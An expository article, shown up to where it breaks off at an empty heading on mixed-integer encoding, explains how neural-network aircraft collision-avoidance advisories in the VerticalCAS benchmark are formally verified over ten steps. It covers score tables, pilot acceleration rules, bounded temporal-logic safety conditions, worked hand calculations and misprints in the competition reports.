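# Formal verification of neural aircraft collision-avoidance advisories over a fixed number of steps

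## What does a neural vertical collision-avoidance system do, and how is an encounter modelled?

An airborne collision avoidance system is the last safeguard against mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby traffic and, when a collision looks likely within the next minute, tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of the two. The systems that regulators have accepted choose this advice using either hand-written rules or a large table of numbers. Researchers have proposed replacing the table with a small neural network, which takes up less space. But nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will advise in every possible encounter, and simulation can cover only a finite number of them. Researchers are therefore interested in *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof, carried out mostly by software, to show that an aircraft following the network's advice keeps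 clear of the other aircraft.

The *ownship* is the aircraft that carries the system and receives its advice, and the *intruder* is the aircraft it must avoid. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when the two are less than 100 ft apart vertically and less than 500 ft apart horizontally at the same time. A common test case is VerticalCAS, an open research system. The usual question about it is whether, from a given set of starting states, the intruder's altitude stays more than 100 ft away from the ownship's for a set number of one-second steps.

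### From rules to a table of scores

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trace today's equipment to two collisions in the United States, over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The collisions led to mandates for large aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control and follows if-then rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both fall below certain thresholds, it issues an alert or, when the threat is greater, an instruction to manoeuvre. To choose the instruction, it projects one standard climb and one standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest instruction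 in that direction that still leaves the required gap.

Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. But its projections are wrong when someone behaves differently than its rules assume. That played a part in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Denser traffic also caused more nuisance alerts, and the rules had become so interdependent that engineers could not easily predict how a small change would affect safety or the alert rate.

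ACAS X, the successor, replaces the rules with a numeric table. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table holds one number per available advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the best number. The VerticalCAS papers call these numbers scores, and the highest is best. Some texts use costs instead, which have the opposite sign, so the lowest is best. The numbers come from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It consists of the states the encounter can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action.

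For vertical advice the state has five variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time to loss of horizontal separation, written τ. The last of these keeps the table manageable. Vertical manoeuvres do nothing to the horizontal geometry, so the designers fold all of it into a single countdown. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, define it as

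τ = (r − r_p) / r_v

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, r_p is the 500 ft radius from the NMAC definition, and r_v is the speed at which the distance closes. Two aircraft 10,500 ft apart and closing at 400 ft/s have τ = 25 s. When τ reaches zero, only vertical separation can prevent an NMAC.

Dynamic programming then fills the table. Write Q(s, a) for the score of advisory a in state s. All scores start at zero, and the computer applies the following update until they settle:

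Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is over all advisories a′ that the system could issue there. The discount factor γ makes the process converge. The value of an advisory is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it can lead to, assuming the system chooses the best advisory from then on. In VerticalCAS, each aircraft takes its middle acceleration with probability one half and each of its two extreme accelerations with probability one quarter, which gives nine possible next states. The reward function penalizes NMACs, any alert, reversals of direction, and advisories that strengthen an earlier one.

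A table computed this way is optimal on average but not guaranteed to be safe, so a neural network cannot inherit a safety guarantee from it. The table balances the risk of an NMAC against the disturbance to the pilot. It also contains regions, as Katz and colleagues show for a simplified version, where a collision is imminent but the best-scoring choice is no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would now be enough to avoid it. Julian and colleagues found the same behaviour in VerticalCAS and worked around it by using the advisory for τ = 6 s whenever τ drops below 6 s.

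### Compressing the table

Because some ACAS X systems were still in development and not public, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses VerticalCAS, a system inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa, the variant for large crewed aircraft. VerticalCAS has a score table that covers 65 relative altitudes, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 values of τ and nine previous advisories. The table holds nine scores for each of about 36 million states and takes up 1.22 GB. Certified avionics hardware has little memory, and each additional variable multiplies the size of the table.

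A neural network can replace the table because it is a formula with adjustable constants. Once the constants are fitted so that the formula approximates the scores, only the constants need to be stored. Julian and Kochenderfer fitted nine networks that together take up 103 KB and reproduce the table's advisory 94.9% of the time. The networks approximate the scores rather than just the best-scoring advisory because systems like ACAS X combine scores when more than one intruder is near.

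If the network slightly undervalues the best advisory and slightly overvalues another, their ranking can flip and change the advice the pilot receives. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore use an error measure that penalizes these errors more heavily, whereas ordinary curve fitting treats all errors alike. The penalty for overvaluing the best advisory or undervaluing an inferior one is the error's square. The penalty for overvaluing an inferior advisory is 40 times the sum of the error's square and its absolute value, and for undervaluing the best advisory it is 320 times that sum.

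The compression factor of roughly 12,000 overstates the saving, because the 1.22 GB table covers 39 vertical rates of the intruder, whereas the 103 KB networks cover only an intruder in level flight. One slice of the table for a level intruder would take about 31 MB, so the like-for-like saving is closer to a factor of 300, which is still large. The 94.9% agreement between network and table leaves about one case in twenty where they disagree. An overall percentage doesn't show whether those cases lie along the border between two similar advisories, where they are harmless, or right beside the intruder. Any safety argument therefore has to be made about the network itself.

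### Nine small networks

The networks that later became a shared test problem are a little smaller. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, describe nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, turned this design into a benchmark for ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on common problems. The latest edition still includes the benchmark (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The storage and accuracy figures above are for networks with 25 units per layer, so the 94.9% accuracy was not measured on the benchmark networks.

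The three inputs are

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, in feet (negative when the intruder is below);
- ḣ₀, the ownship's climb rate (negative in a descent);
- τ, in seconds.

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The last layer does the same without the cut-off at zero, and outputs nine scores. These operations make the network piecewise linear, a property that exact verification methods rely on. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of h, ḣ₀ and τ.

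At each second the previous advisory determines which of the nine networks to evaluate, and the highest of that network's nine scores determines the new advisory:

adv′ = argmax N_adv(h, ḣ₀, τ)

The new advisory then selects the network for the following second. Because the system takes the previous advisory into account, it can give consistent advice from one second to the next. Using nine small networks is faster than using one large network with the previous advisory as an extra input, because only one small network runs at a time.

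The table has five state variables. The previous advisory selects the network, and the other four can serve as inputs. The VerticalCAS networks of Julian and colleagues use all four, including the intruder's vertical rate, and have six hidden layers of 45 units. Julian and Kochenderfer used smaller networks with three inputs, dropping the intruder's vertical rate because they meant to analyse only encounters in which the intruder flies level. With the rate fixed at zero, the input would have enlarged the networks and the verification problem for no gain. They left climbing and descending intruders to future work. The benchmark inherits this restriction, so no proof about its networks covers an intruder that changes altitude.

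### What each advisory allows the pilot to do

An advisory specifies a target vertical rate, but the aircraft's motion also depends on how hard the pilot accelerates towards it. For each advisory, the benchmark allows the pilot a short list of accelerations, given as fractions of g = 32.2 ft/s².

| Advisory | Instruction | Climb rate that complies | Accelerations allowed | In ft/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
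| COC | Clear of conflict | any | −g/8, 0, g/8 | −4.0, 0, 4.0 |
| DNC | Do not climb | 0 or less | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 | −10.7, −9.4, −8.1 |
| DND | Do not descend | 0 or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 | 8.1, 9.4, 10.7 |
| DES1500 | Descend at least 1500 ft/min | −1500 ft/min or less | −g/3, −7g/24, −g/4 | −10.7, −9.4, −8.1 |
| CL1500 | Climb at least 1500 ft/min | 1500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24, g/3 | 8.1, 9.4, 10.7 |
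| SDES1500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1500 ft/min | −1500 ft/min or less | −g/3 | −10.7 |
| SCL1500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1500 ft/min | 1500 ft/min or more | g/3 | 10.7 |
| SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 2500 ft/min | −2500 ft/min or less | −g/3 | −10.7 |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 2500 ft/min | 2500 ft/min or more | g/3 | 10.7 |

Under a compliance rule, for every advisory except COC, the pilot's acceleration is zero if the new advisory is the same as the previous one and the current climb rate already complies with it. Otherwise, the pilot takes an acceleration from the list.

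Both conditions matter, and the first has an odd effect. Suppose the ownship is descending at 20 ft/s and the advisory changes from COC to "do not climb". The aircraft already complies, but because the advisory is new, the benchmark pilot still pushes the nose down for one second and ends up descending at between 28 and 31 ft/s. The Julian and Kochenderfer paper that introduced the 20-unit networks has a more natural rule, under which a pilot who already complies continues at the current rate.

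That paper also differs from the benchmark in letting the pilot choose any acceleration in a range, for instance anything from g/4 to g/3 after CL1500. The benchmark keeps only the two ends of the range and the midpoint, so a proof for it covers a pilot with at most three accelerations to choose from. Over a single second, the two ends bound the effect of every acceleration between them, since altitude and climb rate vary linearly with the acceleration. Over several seconds they may not, because an in-between acceleration leads to an in-between state, where the network might issue an advisory that it issues at neither end.

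That pilot also reacts at once, where the TCAS logic plans for a five-second delay.

### One second of an encounter

With the advisory and the acceleration settled, elementary mechanics gives the next state. Write ḧ₀ for the ownship's acceleration and k for the number of steps taken. With a step of one second, and all rates in feet per second:

h(k+1) = h(k) − ḣ₀(k) − ½ ḧ₀(k)

ḣ₀(k+1) = ḣ₀(k) + ḧ₀(k)

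τ(k+1) = τ(k) − 1

adv(k+1) = adv′

The minus signs in the first line follow from the definition of h. The intruder holds its altitude, so when the ownship climbs, the intruder's relative altitude falls.

Take an intruder 130 ft below an ownship that is descending towards it at 20 ft/s, with τ = 25 s and COC as the previous advisory. (The benchmark's own starting states look much like this.) COC selects the first network, which receives h = −130, the descent rate and τ = 25, and returns nine scores. Suppose the highest belongs to CL1500. The advisory is new and the aircraft is not climbing, so the pilot must accelerate upwards, at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3:

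| Acceleration (ft/s²) | New h (ft) | New climb rate (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.05 | −130 + 20 − 4.03 = −114.0 | −11.95 |
| 9.39 | −130 + 20 − 4.70 = −114.7 | −10.61 |
| 10.73 | −130 + 20 − 5.37 = −115.4 | −9.27 |

In each case τ falls to 24 and CL1500 becomes the previous advisory, so its network chooses the next one. The aircraft are about 15 ft closer even though the pilot followed the advisory, because a descent of 20 ft/s takes a couple of seconds to cancel. The three outcomes differ by little more than a foot. If the next advisory is CL1500 again, then after that step a pilot who keeps choosing the weakest acceleration is 106.1 ft above the intruder, and one who keeps choosing the strongest is 111.5 ft above. Both heights are close to the NMAC limit of 100 ft, so the pilot's choice of acceleration can decide whether an encounter counts as safe.

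Three choices per second give up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds, too many for some tools to follow efficiently. For those tools, the competition permits two simplified pilots. One always takes the middle acceleration: zero after COC, 7g/24 up or down after the ordinary advisories, and the single permitted value after the strengthened ones. The other always takes the acceleration that brings the ownship closer to the intruder or, as Johnson and colleagues add, leaves it less far away. In the example above, that pilot would choose 8.05 ft/s².

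The competition texts call this second rule the worst case. It is the worst case for the next second, but it may not be over ten seconds, because a choice that keeps the aircraft slightly further apart now might lead the networks to issue a less helpful advisory later. Both simplified pilots always pick from the permitted list, so a violation under either rule is also a violation of the full benchmark. A proof of safety under either rule, however, covers only the sequences of choices that rule produces.

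### Misprints in the benchmark text

The competition reports by Johnson and colleagues and by Sasaki and colleagues both misprint the advisory rates in feet per second, for example "Climb at least 1500 ft/s", which would be supersonic. The source system uses feet per minute, and 1500 ft/min is 25 ft/s. Anyone who implements the benchmark from these reports alone will model the ownship's response incorrectly, because the compliance rule uses the advisory rate to decide when the ownship stops accelerating. Starting from a descent of 20 ft/s and accelerating upward at 9.39 ft/s², the ownship passes 25 ft/s after five seconds and should then stop accelerating. With the threshold at 1500 ft/s, it would keep accelerating until the end of the ten steps, move away from the intruder faster than it should, and make the system look safer than it is.

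τ has a misprint of its own. Sasaki and colleagues state in prose that τ decreases by one each second, but their update equation adds the time step. The 2020 report subtracts it, as does the paper from which both take the equation. Since τ is an input to the networks, the wrong sign would feed them a countdown that runs backwards, from 25 s up to 35 s instead of down to 15 s. At least one competing tool evidently has it right, since the plots in the 2026 report for CORA, a reachability program from Munich, show τ falling.

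The documentation of another competing tool, JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, gives the advisories correctly in ft/min, and its code converts the ownship's rate from ft/s before testing for compliance. However, the same code passes the rate to the networks without that conversion, after dividing it by 5000, which matches the full width of the range from −2500 to 2500 ft/min that Julian and Kochenderfer give for this input. Unless the stored network files contain a conversion, the networks would receive a descent of 20 ft/s as 20 ft/min, which is almost level flight. A proof about such a system would still be mathematically valid, but it would apply to an aircraft whose vertical-speed reading is wrong by a factor of 60.

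Both competition reports describe the benchmark as a closed-loop variant of ACAS X. Julian and colleagues are more careful and state that VerticalCAS is not the system that will fly on real aircraft.

### Checking an output and checking the loop

The simplest way to verify a network is to check that each single output has a certain property for every input in some region. Software for this already existed when VerticalCAS appeared. Reluplex, for example, extends a classical method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, and searches for an input that breaks the property. It was used early on to confirm that prototype networks for unmanned aircraft advise a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. They should hold, but proving them does not establish that the aircraft stays safe over time.

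Julian and colleagues checked a stricter property of individual advisories. They call an advisory "safeable" if, after one second of following it, some strengthened or reversed advisory can still prevent an NMAC. They then used Reluplex to search for situations in which their four-input networks give an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists, and found 3,957 in 42,032 queries. If there had been none, safety over time would have followed, because the aircraft would always have had a way to avoid an NMAC. The actual result supports a much weaker conclusion, since each counterexample is a bad advisory at one point in the input space, and the search does not show that any real encounter reaches that point.

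To find out, one has to study the *closed loop* of network, pilot and aircraft together. The advisory changes the climb rate, the climb rate changes the relative altitude, and the new state goes back into a network, possibly a different one. A closed-loop check takes a set of starting states and covers everything that can follow over a given number of steps, the *horizon*. The states the loop can be in after a given number of steps form the *reachable set*. Computing this set exactly often takes too much computation, so many methods compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If the larger set avoids the unsafe altitudes at every step, the system is safe from those starting states over the horizon. If it touches them, the check is inconclusive, because the unsafe states in the set may be unreachable.

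A verification method is *sound* if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict and raises no false alarms. Over-approximation keeps a method sound but makes it incomplete, so Julian and Kochenderfer do not call VerticalCAS unsafe when their computed set reaches an NMAC. Simulation can find violations, but no number of uneventful runs proves that there are none.

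In a small experiment by Julian and Kochenderfer, random sampling came within one case of matching a complete check. They used a textbook control problem in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, divided the state space into 341,523 cells, and recorded which actions the network could choose in each. ReluVal, a complete checker, found 344,127 combinations of cell and action. Sampling 100 random points in each cell found 344,126. That is good enough for most purposes, but the missing combination could be the one that matters. Reluplex, which is also complete in theory, reported 344,130. The three extra combinations lay just outside their cells, within the program's numerical tolerance, and disappeared when the tolerance was tightened. Completeness in practice therefore depends on how a program handles rounding.

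The competition reports use three verdicts. *Verified* means the tool has proved the property for all the starting states considered. *Falsified* means it has found a run that violates the property. CORA searches for violations by random simulation, then recomputes any violating run with guaranteed error bounds, because a simulation in ordinary computer arithmetic is not a proof. *Unknown* means the method could not decide. Sasaki and colleagues report an example from a spacecraft-docking problem, where CORA's simulated runs look stable but its computed set grows too large over time to prove anything.

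The check of the loop can be incomplete even when the check of the network is complete. Julian and Kochenderfer used Reluplex to find exactly, up to that tolerance, which advisories VerticalCAS can give somewhere in each small cell of states. They then assumed that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, which enlarged the reachable set and allowed more false alarms.

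## Which starting states are checked, and what must hold at each step?

The benchmark's starting states and its safety condition both come from Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. A forum user named ttj, in the *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, put their version of VerticalCAS forward for the competition, and the organisers have kept its starting states unchanged up to the 2026 edition. An encounter begins with

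- h(0) anywhere from −133 to −129 ft;
- a climb rate ḣ₀(0) of −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5 ft/s;
- τ(0) = 25 s;
- COC as the previous advisory.

The ownship is about 130 ft above the intruder and descending towards it at 1170, 1350, 1530 or 1710 ft/min. The system has not yet alerted the pilot, and 25 seconds remain until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Akintunde and colleagues describe the situation as potentially risky.

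This initial set is very small. It consists of four line segments, each 4 ft long, along which only the altitude varies. The networks accept relative altitudes from −3000 to 3000 ft, climb rates up to about 42 ft/s in either direction, and any τ from 0 to 40 s. Each segment covers 1/1500 of the altitude range, at a single climb rate, τ and previous advisory. A proof for the segment at −19.5 ft/s does not cover a descent at 20 ft/s, or the same descent with τ = 24 s. By comparison, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyzes VerticalCAS for altitudes up to 8000 ft either way, vertical speeds up to 100 ft/s, and τ from 6 to 40 s.

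### A logic for branching futures

In VerticalCAS, the starting state determines the networks' advice, but the pilot's acceleration can vary. There can be three different states after one second, nine after two, and so on, so the possible futures form a tree. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal version, includes a frozen-lake example with the same kind of branching. An agent chooses a direction to walk, but the ice may carry it to the left or right of that direction instead.

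A *path* is one route through the tree, with one choice of acceleration at every second. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a language for statements about such trees. Each of its temporal operators combines a claim about paths (A for "on every path", E for "on at least one path") with a claim about time. Akintunde and colleagues use a bounded version, in which every operator carries a fixed number of steps:

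| Formula | Meaning at a given state |
|---|---|
| AX^k φ | On every path, φ holds after k steps |
| EX^k φ | On at least one path, φ holds after k steps |
| AG^k φ | On every path, φ holds after each of steps 1 to k |

Here φ can be a linear inequality about the state, such as h > 100, or a combination of formulas using "and" and "or". The language has no symbol for "not", but the negation of every formula can still be written as a formula. If AX^k φ is false, then EX^k of the negation of φ is true. A single path is therefore enough to show that a claim about every path is false, and an engineer can replay that path.

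(Read to the letter, the paper's formal definition counts the starting state as step 1, which would make AX¹ a statement about the present. Its prose and its results count steps after the start, and so does the competition.)

The safety condition for step k is

φ_k = AX^k (h > 100 or h < −100)

or, in words, whatever the pilot does, the intruder is more than 100 ft above or below the ownship after k steps. A separation of exactly 100 ft counts as unsafe. The system satisfies φ_k only if the formula is true at every starting state, so the condition covers all starting altitudes as well as all pilot choices. The "or" sits inside the operator, so the paths do not have to agree on a side: the ownship may end up above the intruder on some and below it on others.

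There are two reasons for fixing k. First, it makes the problem decidable. Akintunde and colleagues prove that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given condition eventually holds on every path. Their proof builds a system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, by storing the contents of its tape in two real numbers. An algorithm that could always answer the unbounded question could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible. Second, malfunctions often show up within a few steps of the start. Akintunde and colleagues call these shallow bugs, and a bounded check is a good way to look for them.

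The theory also requires the pilot to have a limited number of options at each step, so the benchmark has a short list of accelerations.

### Why every step needs its own check

φ_k describes one instant only. An ownship can sink into the unsafe altitude band at step 3 and climb out again by step 4, in which case it fails φ₃ and satisfies φ₄. A check of the last step alone would miss the violation.

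The formula that covers the whole period is

AG^k safe = AX¹ safe and AX² safe and … and AX^k safe

where "safe" stands for "h > 100 or h < −100". Akintunde and colleagues report results for φ₁ to φ₆. The competition extends the horizon and requires the condition at every step from 1 to 10, which amounts to AG¹⁰.

The ten separate verdicts contain more information than the combined one. Once AG^k is false for some k, it stays false for every larger k. The separate verdicts can switch from safe to unsafe and back, so they show when the ownship enters the band and how long it stays there.

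### The four descents by hand

The benchmark is simple enough that its central result can be reproduced on paper. The figures below are hand arithmetic from the equations of motion, not the output of a verification tool. They rest on one assumption, that the networks advise CL1500 ("climb at least 1500 ft/min") at every step. If the pilot also uses the same upward acceleration a each second, the one-second updates add up to

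h(k) = h(0) − v·k − a·k²/2

where v is the initial climb rate, a negative number here. The starting altitude closest to the intruder is h(0) = −129 ft. With the weakest acceleration that CL1500 allows, a = g/4 = 8.05 ft/s², the vertical separation in feet is as follows, with values inside the band in bold.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
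| −19.5 | 113.5 | 106.1 | 106.7 | 115.4 | 132.1 | 156.9 |
| −22.5 | 110.5 | 100.1 | **97.7** | 103.4 | 117.1 | 138.9 |
| −25.5 | 107.5 | **94.1** | **88.7** | **91.4** | 102.1 | 120.9 |
| −28.5 | 104.5 | **88.1** | **79.7** | **79.4** | **87.1** | 102.9 |

At −22.5 ft/s, the ownship clears the band by about an inch at step 2, is inside it at step 3, and is outside it again at step 4. The formula stops applying once the ownship climbs at 25 ft/s, because the pilot then complies with the advisory and stops accelerating. By then, the ownship is clear of the band in all four cases.

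The result changes if the pilot pulls up harder. The next table gives the smallest separation at any step and, in brackets, the steps spent in the band.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | a = g/4 | a = 7g/24 | a = g/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 106.1 (none) | 108.8 (none) | 111.5 (none) |
| −22.5 | 97.7 (3) | 102.8 (none) | 105.5 (none) |
| −25.5 | 88.7 (2 to 4) | 94.8 (2 and 3) | 99.5 (2) |
| −28.5 | 79.4 (2 to 5) | 85.8 (2 to 4) | 91.8 (2 and 3) |

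The column for g/4 agrees with the software's results. Akintunde and colleagues print the end of a violating run for −22.5 ft/s, in which the advisory is CL1500 each time and the pilot accelerates at g/4. At step 3 the intruder is at −97.719 ft, within a hundredth of a foot of the hand calculation. VenMAS, the competition tool developed from their work, considers all the pilot's choices. Johnson and colleagues report that it found violations at exactly the steps marked in bold in the first table. Assuming constant climb advice therefore gives the right result at every step, although the agreement does not prove that the networks advise CL1500 on every path.

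Johnson and colleagues also print violating runs for the two faster descents. Both start from −133 ft, the end of the segment farthest from the intruder. At −25.5 ft/s, the pilot's accelerations, worked out from the printed altitudes, are g/4, g/4, 7g/24 and g/4, which leaves 97.4 ft of separation at step 4. At −28.5 ft/s, they are 7g/24, g/4, g/4, 7g/24 and g/4, which leaves 99.2 ft at step 5. The tool only has to find some violation, not the worst one, and closer approaches are possible in both cases.

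The g/3 column shows that even a perfect collision-avoidance system would fail the benchmark at climb rates of −25.5 and −28.5 ft/s, so failing these two cases is not evidence of bad advice. No advisory permits an upward acceleration greater than g/3. An ownship that starts at −129 ft with a climb rate of −25.5 ft/s is therefore at most 99.5 ft above the intruder at step 2, whatever the networks advise. Diving under the intruder does not help, because the ownship would have to cross an unsafe band 200 ft deep. At −28.5 ft/s, the same is true of the entire segment, and even an ownship that starts at −133 ft is at most 97.5 ft above the intruder. The weaker formula EX² safe is therefore false for both climb rates.

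The networks' choice of advisory affects the outcome in the two gentler descents. At −19.5 ft/s, a climb advisory is enough. At −22.5 ft/s, the violation depends on the pilot being free to respond weakly. SCL1500, the strengthened version of the same advisory, allows only g/3 and would have kept the aircraft at least 105.5 ft apart. But when Julian and Kochenderfer computed the scores, they penalized jumps from a weak advisory such as COC straight to a strong one such as SCL1500, which favors starting with the milder instruction. Whether the resulting 97.7 ft separation is a mistake or an acceptable trade-off for less abrupt advisories depends on what the band is meant to protect against.

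### The unsafe band and a near mid-air collision

The competition texts misleadingly call the band the "NMAC zone". An NMAC also requires the aircraft to be less than 500 ft apart horizontally, and they are much farther apart than that throughout the ten steps. τ starts at 25 s and is still 15 s at step 10. If the aircraft close at 400 ft/s, they are 9300 ft apart horizontally when the −22.5 ft/s case enters the band at step 3, and 6500 ft apart at step 10. Akintunde and colleagues are more careful and write that entering the band "may potentially lead to an NMAC for small values of τ". Julian and Kochenderfer, who designed the networks, tested for an NMAC only at τ = 0.

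The condition is therefore too strict in that a run can violate it and still avoid an NMAC. In the run that fails at step 3, if the system keeps advising CL1500, the ownship reaches a steady climb of 25.8 ft/s after six seconds and is about 629 ft above the intruder when τ reaches zero. If the pilot instead gets no advice and keeps descending at 19.5 ft/s, the ownship passes through the intruder's altitude after 6.6 seconds and violates the condition at every step from 2 to 10. It is 358 ft below the intruder at τ = 0, so there is again no NMAC.

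The condition is also too weak in one respect, because a system could satisfy all ten conditions and still allow an NMAC at τ = 0. Fifteen seconds remain after the last step, which is enough time for an ownship 300 ft above the intruder to descend to the intruder's altitude at 20 ft/s. AG¹⁰ is neither necessary nor sufficient for an encounter to end safely.

The per-step band still has the advantage that it does not depend on τ being right. If the intruder turned or sped up, the aircraft could lose horizontal separation sooner than τ predicts, and vertical separation at every moment would then be valuable. But the benchmark has no such intruder, and its τ falls by exactly one each second. The band is therefore best seen as a clearly defined test for verification tools that resembles the real safety requirement.

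### Between the steps

The condition applies only at whole seconds. In the failing run at −22.5 ft/s, the ownship is in the band from about 2.02 to 3.57 s, so it violates the condition at step 3. A shorter entry could fall between two steps. If the same descent starts at −131.4 ft, the ownship satisfies every φ_k but still enters the band. The separation is 102.5 ft at step 2 and 100.1 ft at step 3, but it drops just below 100 ft at about 2.8 s.

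Within the model, this gap is easy to bound. The acceleration is constant during each second. If the ownship moves steadily towards or away from the intruder throughout that second, the closest point is at one end, where the check looks. If it turns around partway through, it does so within half a second of one of the ends, and at that end the separation is larger than at the turning point by at most

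½ · a · (½)² = a/8

At the strongest acceleration, g/3, the separation between whole-second checks can dip at most 1.34 ft below the smaller of the two checked values. The ownship also cannot cross the whole band between checks, because it would have to cover 200 ft in one second. A check with the limit raised from 100 to 101.35 ft would therefore guarantee 100 ft at every moment.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which studies the ACAS X variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, defines safety over continuous time. A system is safe only if it cannot reach an unsafe state at any instant of the time interval considered.

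### From a range of accelerations to three values

Akintunde and colleagues chose three accelerations to represent each of Julian and Kochenderfer's continuous ranges. All three lie in the original range, so a violation found with them is also a violation of the original system, but a proof that no violation occurs with them does not automatically cover the rest of the range.

In the −22.5 ft/s case, the starting altitudes form an unbroken 4 ft segment. After one second, the three accelerations have turned it into three segments, with climb rates of −14.45, −13.11 and −11.77 ft/s. With a continuous range of accelerations, the ownship could have any climb rate from −14.45 to −11.77 ft/s, but the check covers only those three. If the networks gave bad advice only at, say, −12.5 ft/s, the check would not find it at that step.

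If the advisory never changes, this loss is harmless. Let a₁ be the acceleration in the first second, a₂ in the second, and so on. The altitude after k steps is then

h(k) = h(0) − v·k − [(k − ½)·a₁ + (k − 3/2)·a₂ + … + ½·a_k]

After three steps, for example, the accelerations have weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. All the weights are positive, so a smaller acceleration in any second leaves the ownship lower at every later step, and therefore closer to an intruder below it. The worst case is a pilot who always chooses the smallest acceleration, g/4. The benchmark lists that value, so no acceleration between the listed values can be worse. This argument holds until the climb rate reaches 25 ft/s, which is long enough here.

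The weights also show that the first second matters most. When the ownship starts at −129 ft and −22.5 ft/s, only four of the 27 possible sequences of three accelerations bring it into the band at step 3, and all four begin with g/4. If the pilot pulls up at 7g/24 in the first second, the ownship stays out of the band, even with g/4 in the next two seconds.

This makes the violation uncommon but not hard to find by chance. The benchmark's simulation script picks one of the three accelerations at random each second, according to a reply in the thread that ttj started. If the advisory is always CL1500 and the starting altitude is also random, about one in 21 runs from the −22.5 ft/s segment enters the band.

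### From every path to one

The competition's two simplified pilots reduce the tree to a single path for each starting state. In the second table, the middle pilot's path, which uses 7g/24 each second, never comes closer than 102.8 ft in the −22.5 ft/s case, so it misses the violation. Tools that follow this pilot report the case as verified, while those that follow the worst-case pilot report it as falsified, as Sasaki and colleagues do for CORA. Both verdicts are correct for the path checked, but only the falsified verdict settles the benchmark's original question of whether every path is safe.

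When the aircraft starts above the intruder and is always advised to climb, the worst-case pilot always chooses an acceleration of g/4. By the argument from the weights, this path has the smallest separation of any path at every step, so in this case checking it alone is equivalent to checking the whole tree.

The argument fails once different paths receive different advice. Suppose that, after the first second of the −22.5 ft/s case, the networks gave SCL1500 to a pilot who had responded weakly and COC to one who had responded strongly. This example is invented, and nothing in the published results suggests that VerticalCAS behaves this way here.

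| | Weak first response | Strong first response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the first second | g/4 | g/3 |
| h after step 1 (ft) | −110.5 | −111.9 |
| Climb rate after step 1 (ft/s) | −14.5 | −11.8 |
| Next advisory (supposed) | SCL1500 | COC |
| Acceleration in the next second | g/3 | −g/8 |
| h after step 2 (ft) | −101.4 | **−98.1** |

The pilot who was farther from the intruder after step 1 ends up in the band, because COC allows the nose to go down again. The worst-case rule misses that path because it picks g/4 in the first second, which leaves the ownship closer to the intruder after step 1, and then follows the left-hand column. If SCL1500 continues, the separation grows to 103.1 ft at step 3. A tool that follows only this path reports the encounter as safe and misses the violation at step 2, which a check of every path finds.

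## How can mixed-integer programming decide the question exactly?

Checking every path means covering all the pilot's choices, which triple in number each second, and the infinitely many altitudes in a 4 ft segment. Akintunde and colleagues handle both by searching directly for a violation. They express everything that must be true of an encounter that ends up in the unsafe altitude band as constraints on unknown numbers, then pass the constraints to a solver. Any numbers that satisfy all the constraints describe a violating encounter. If the solver establishes that no such numbers exist, this proves that no encounter violates the condition.

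The constraints form a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns can be any real number and others must be whole numbers. Most MILPs in industry also have a quantity to maximise or minimise, but here it only matters whether a solution exists.

Mixed-integer programming works here because the networks and the aircraft model are both piecewise linear. Linear constraints can describe each piece, and variables restricted to 0 or 1 select which piece applies.

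### One hidden unit

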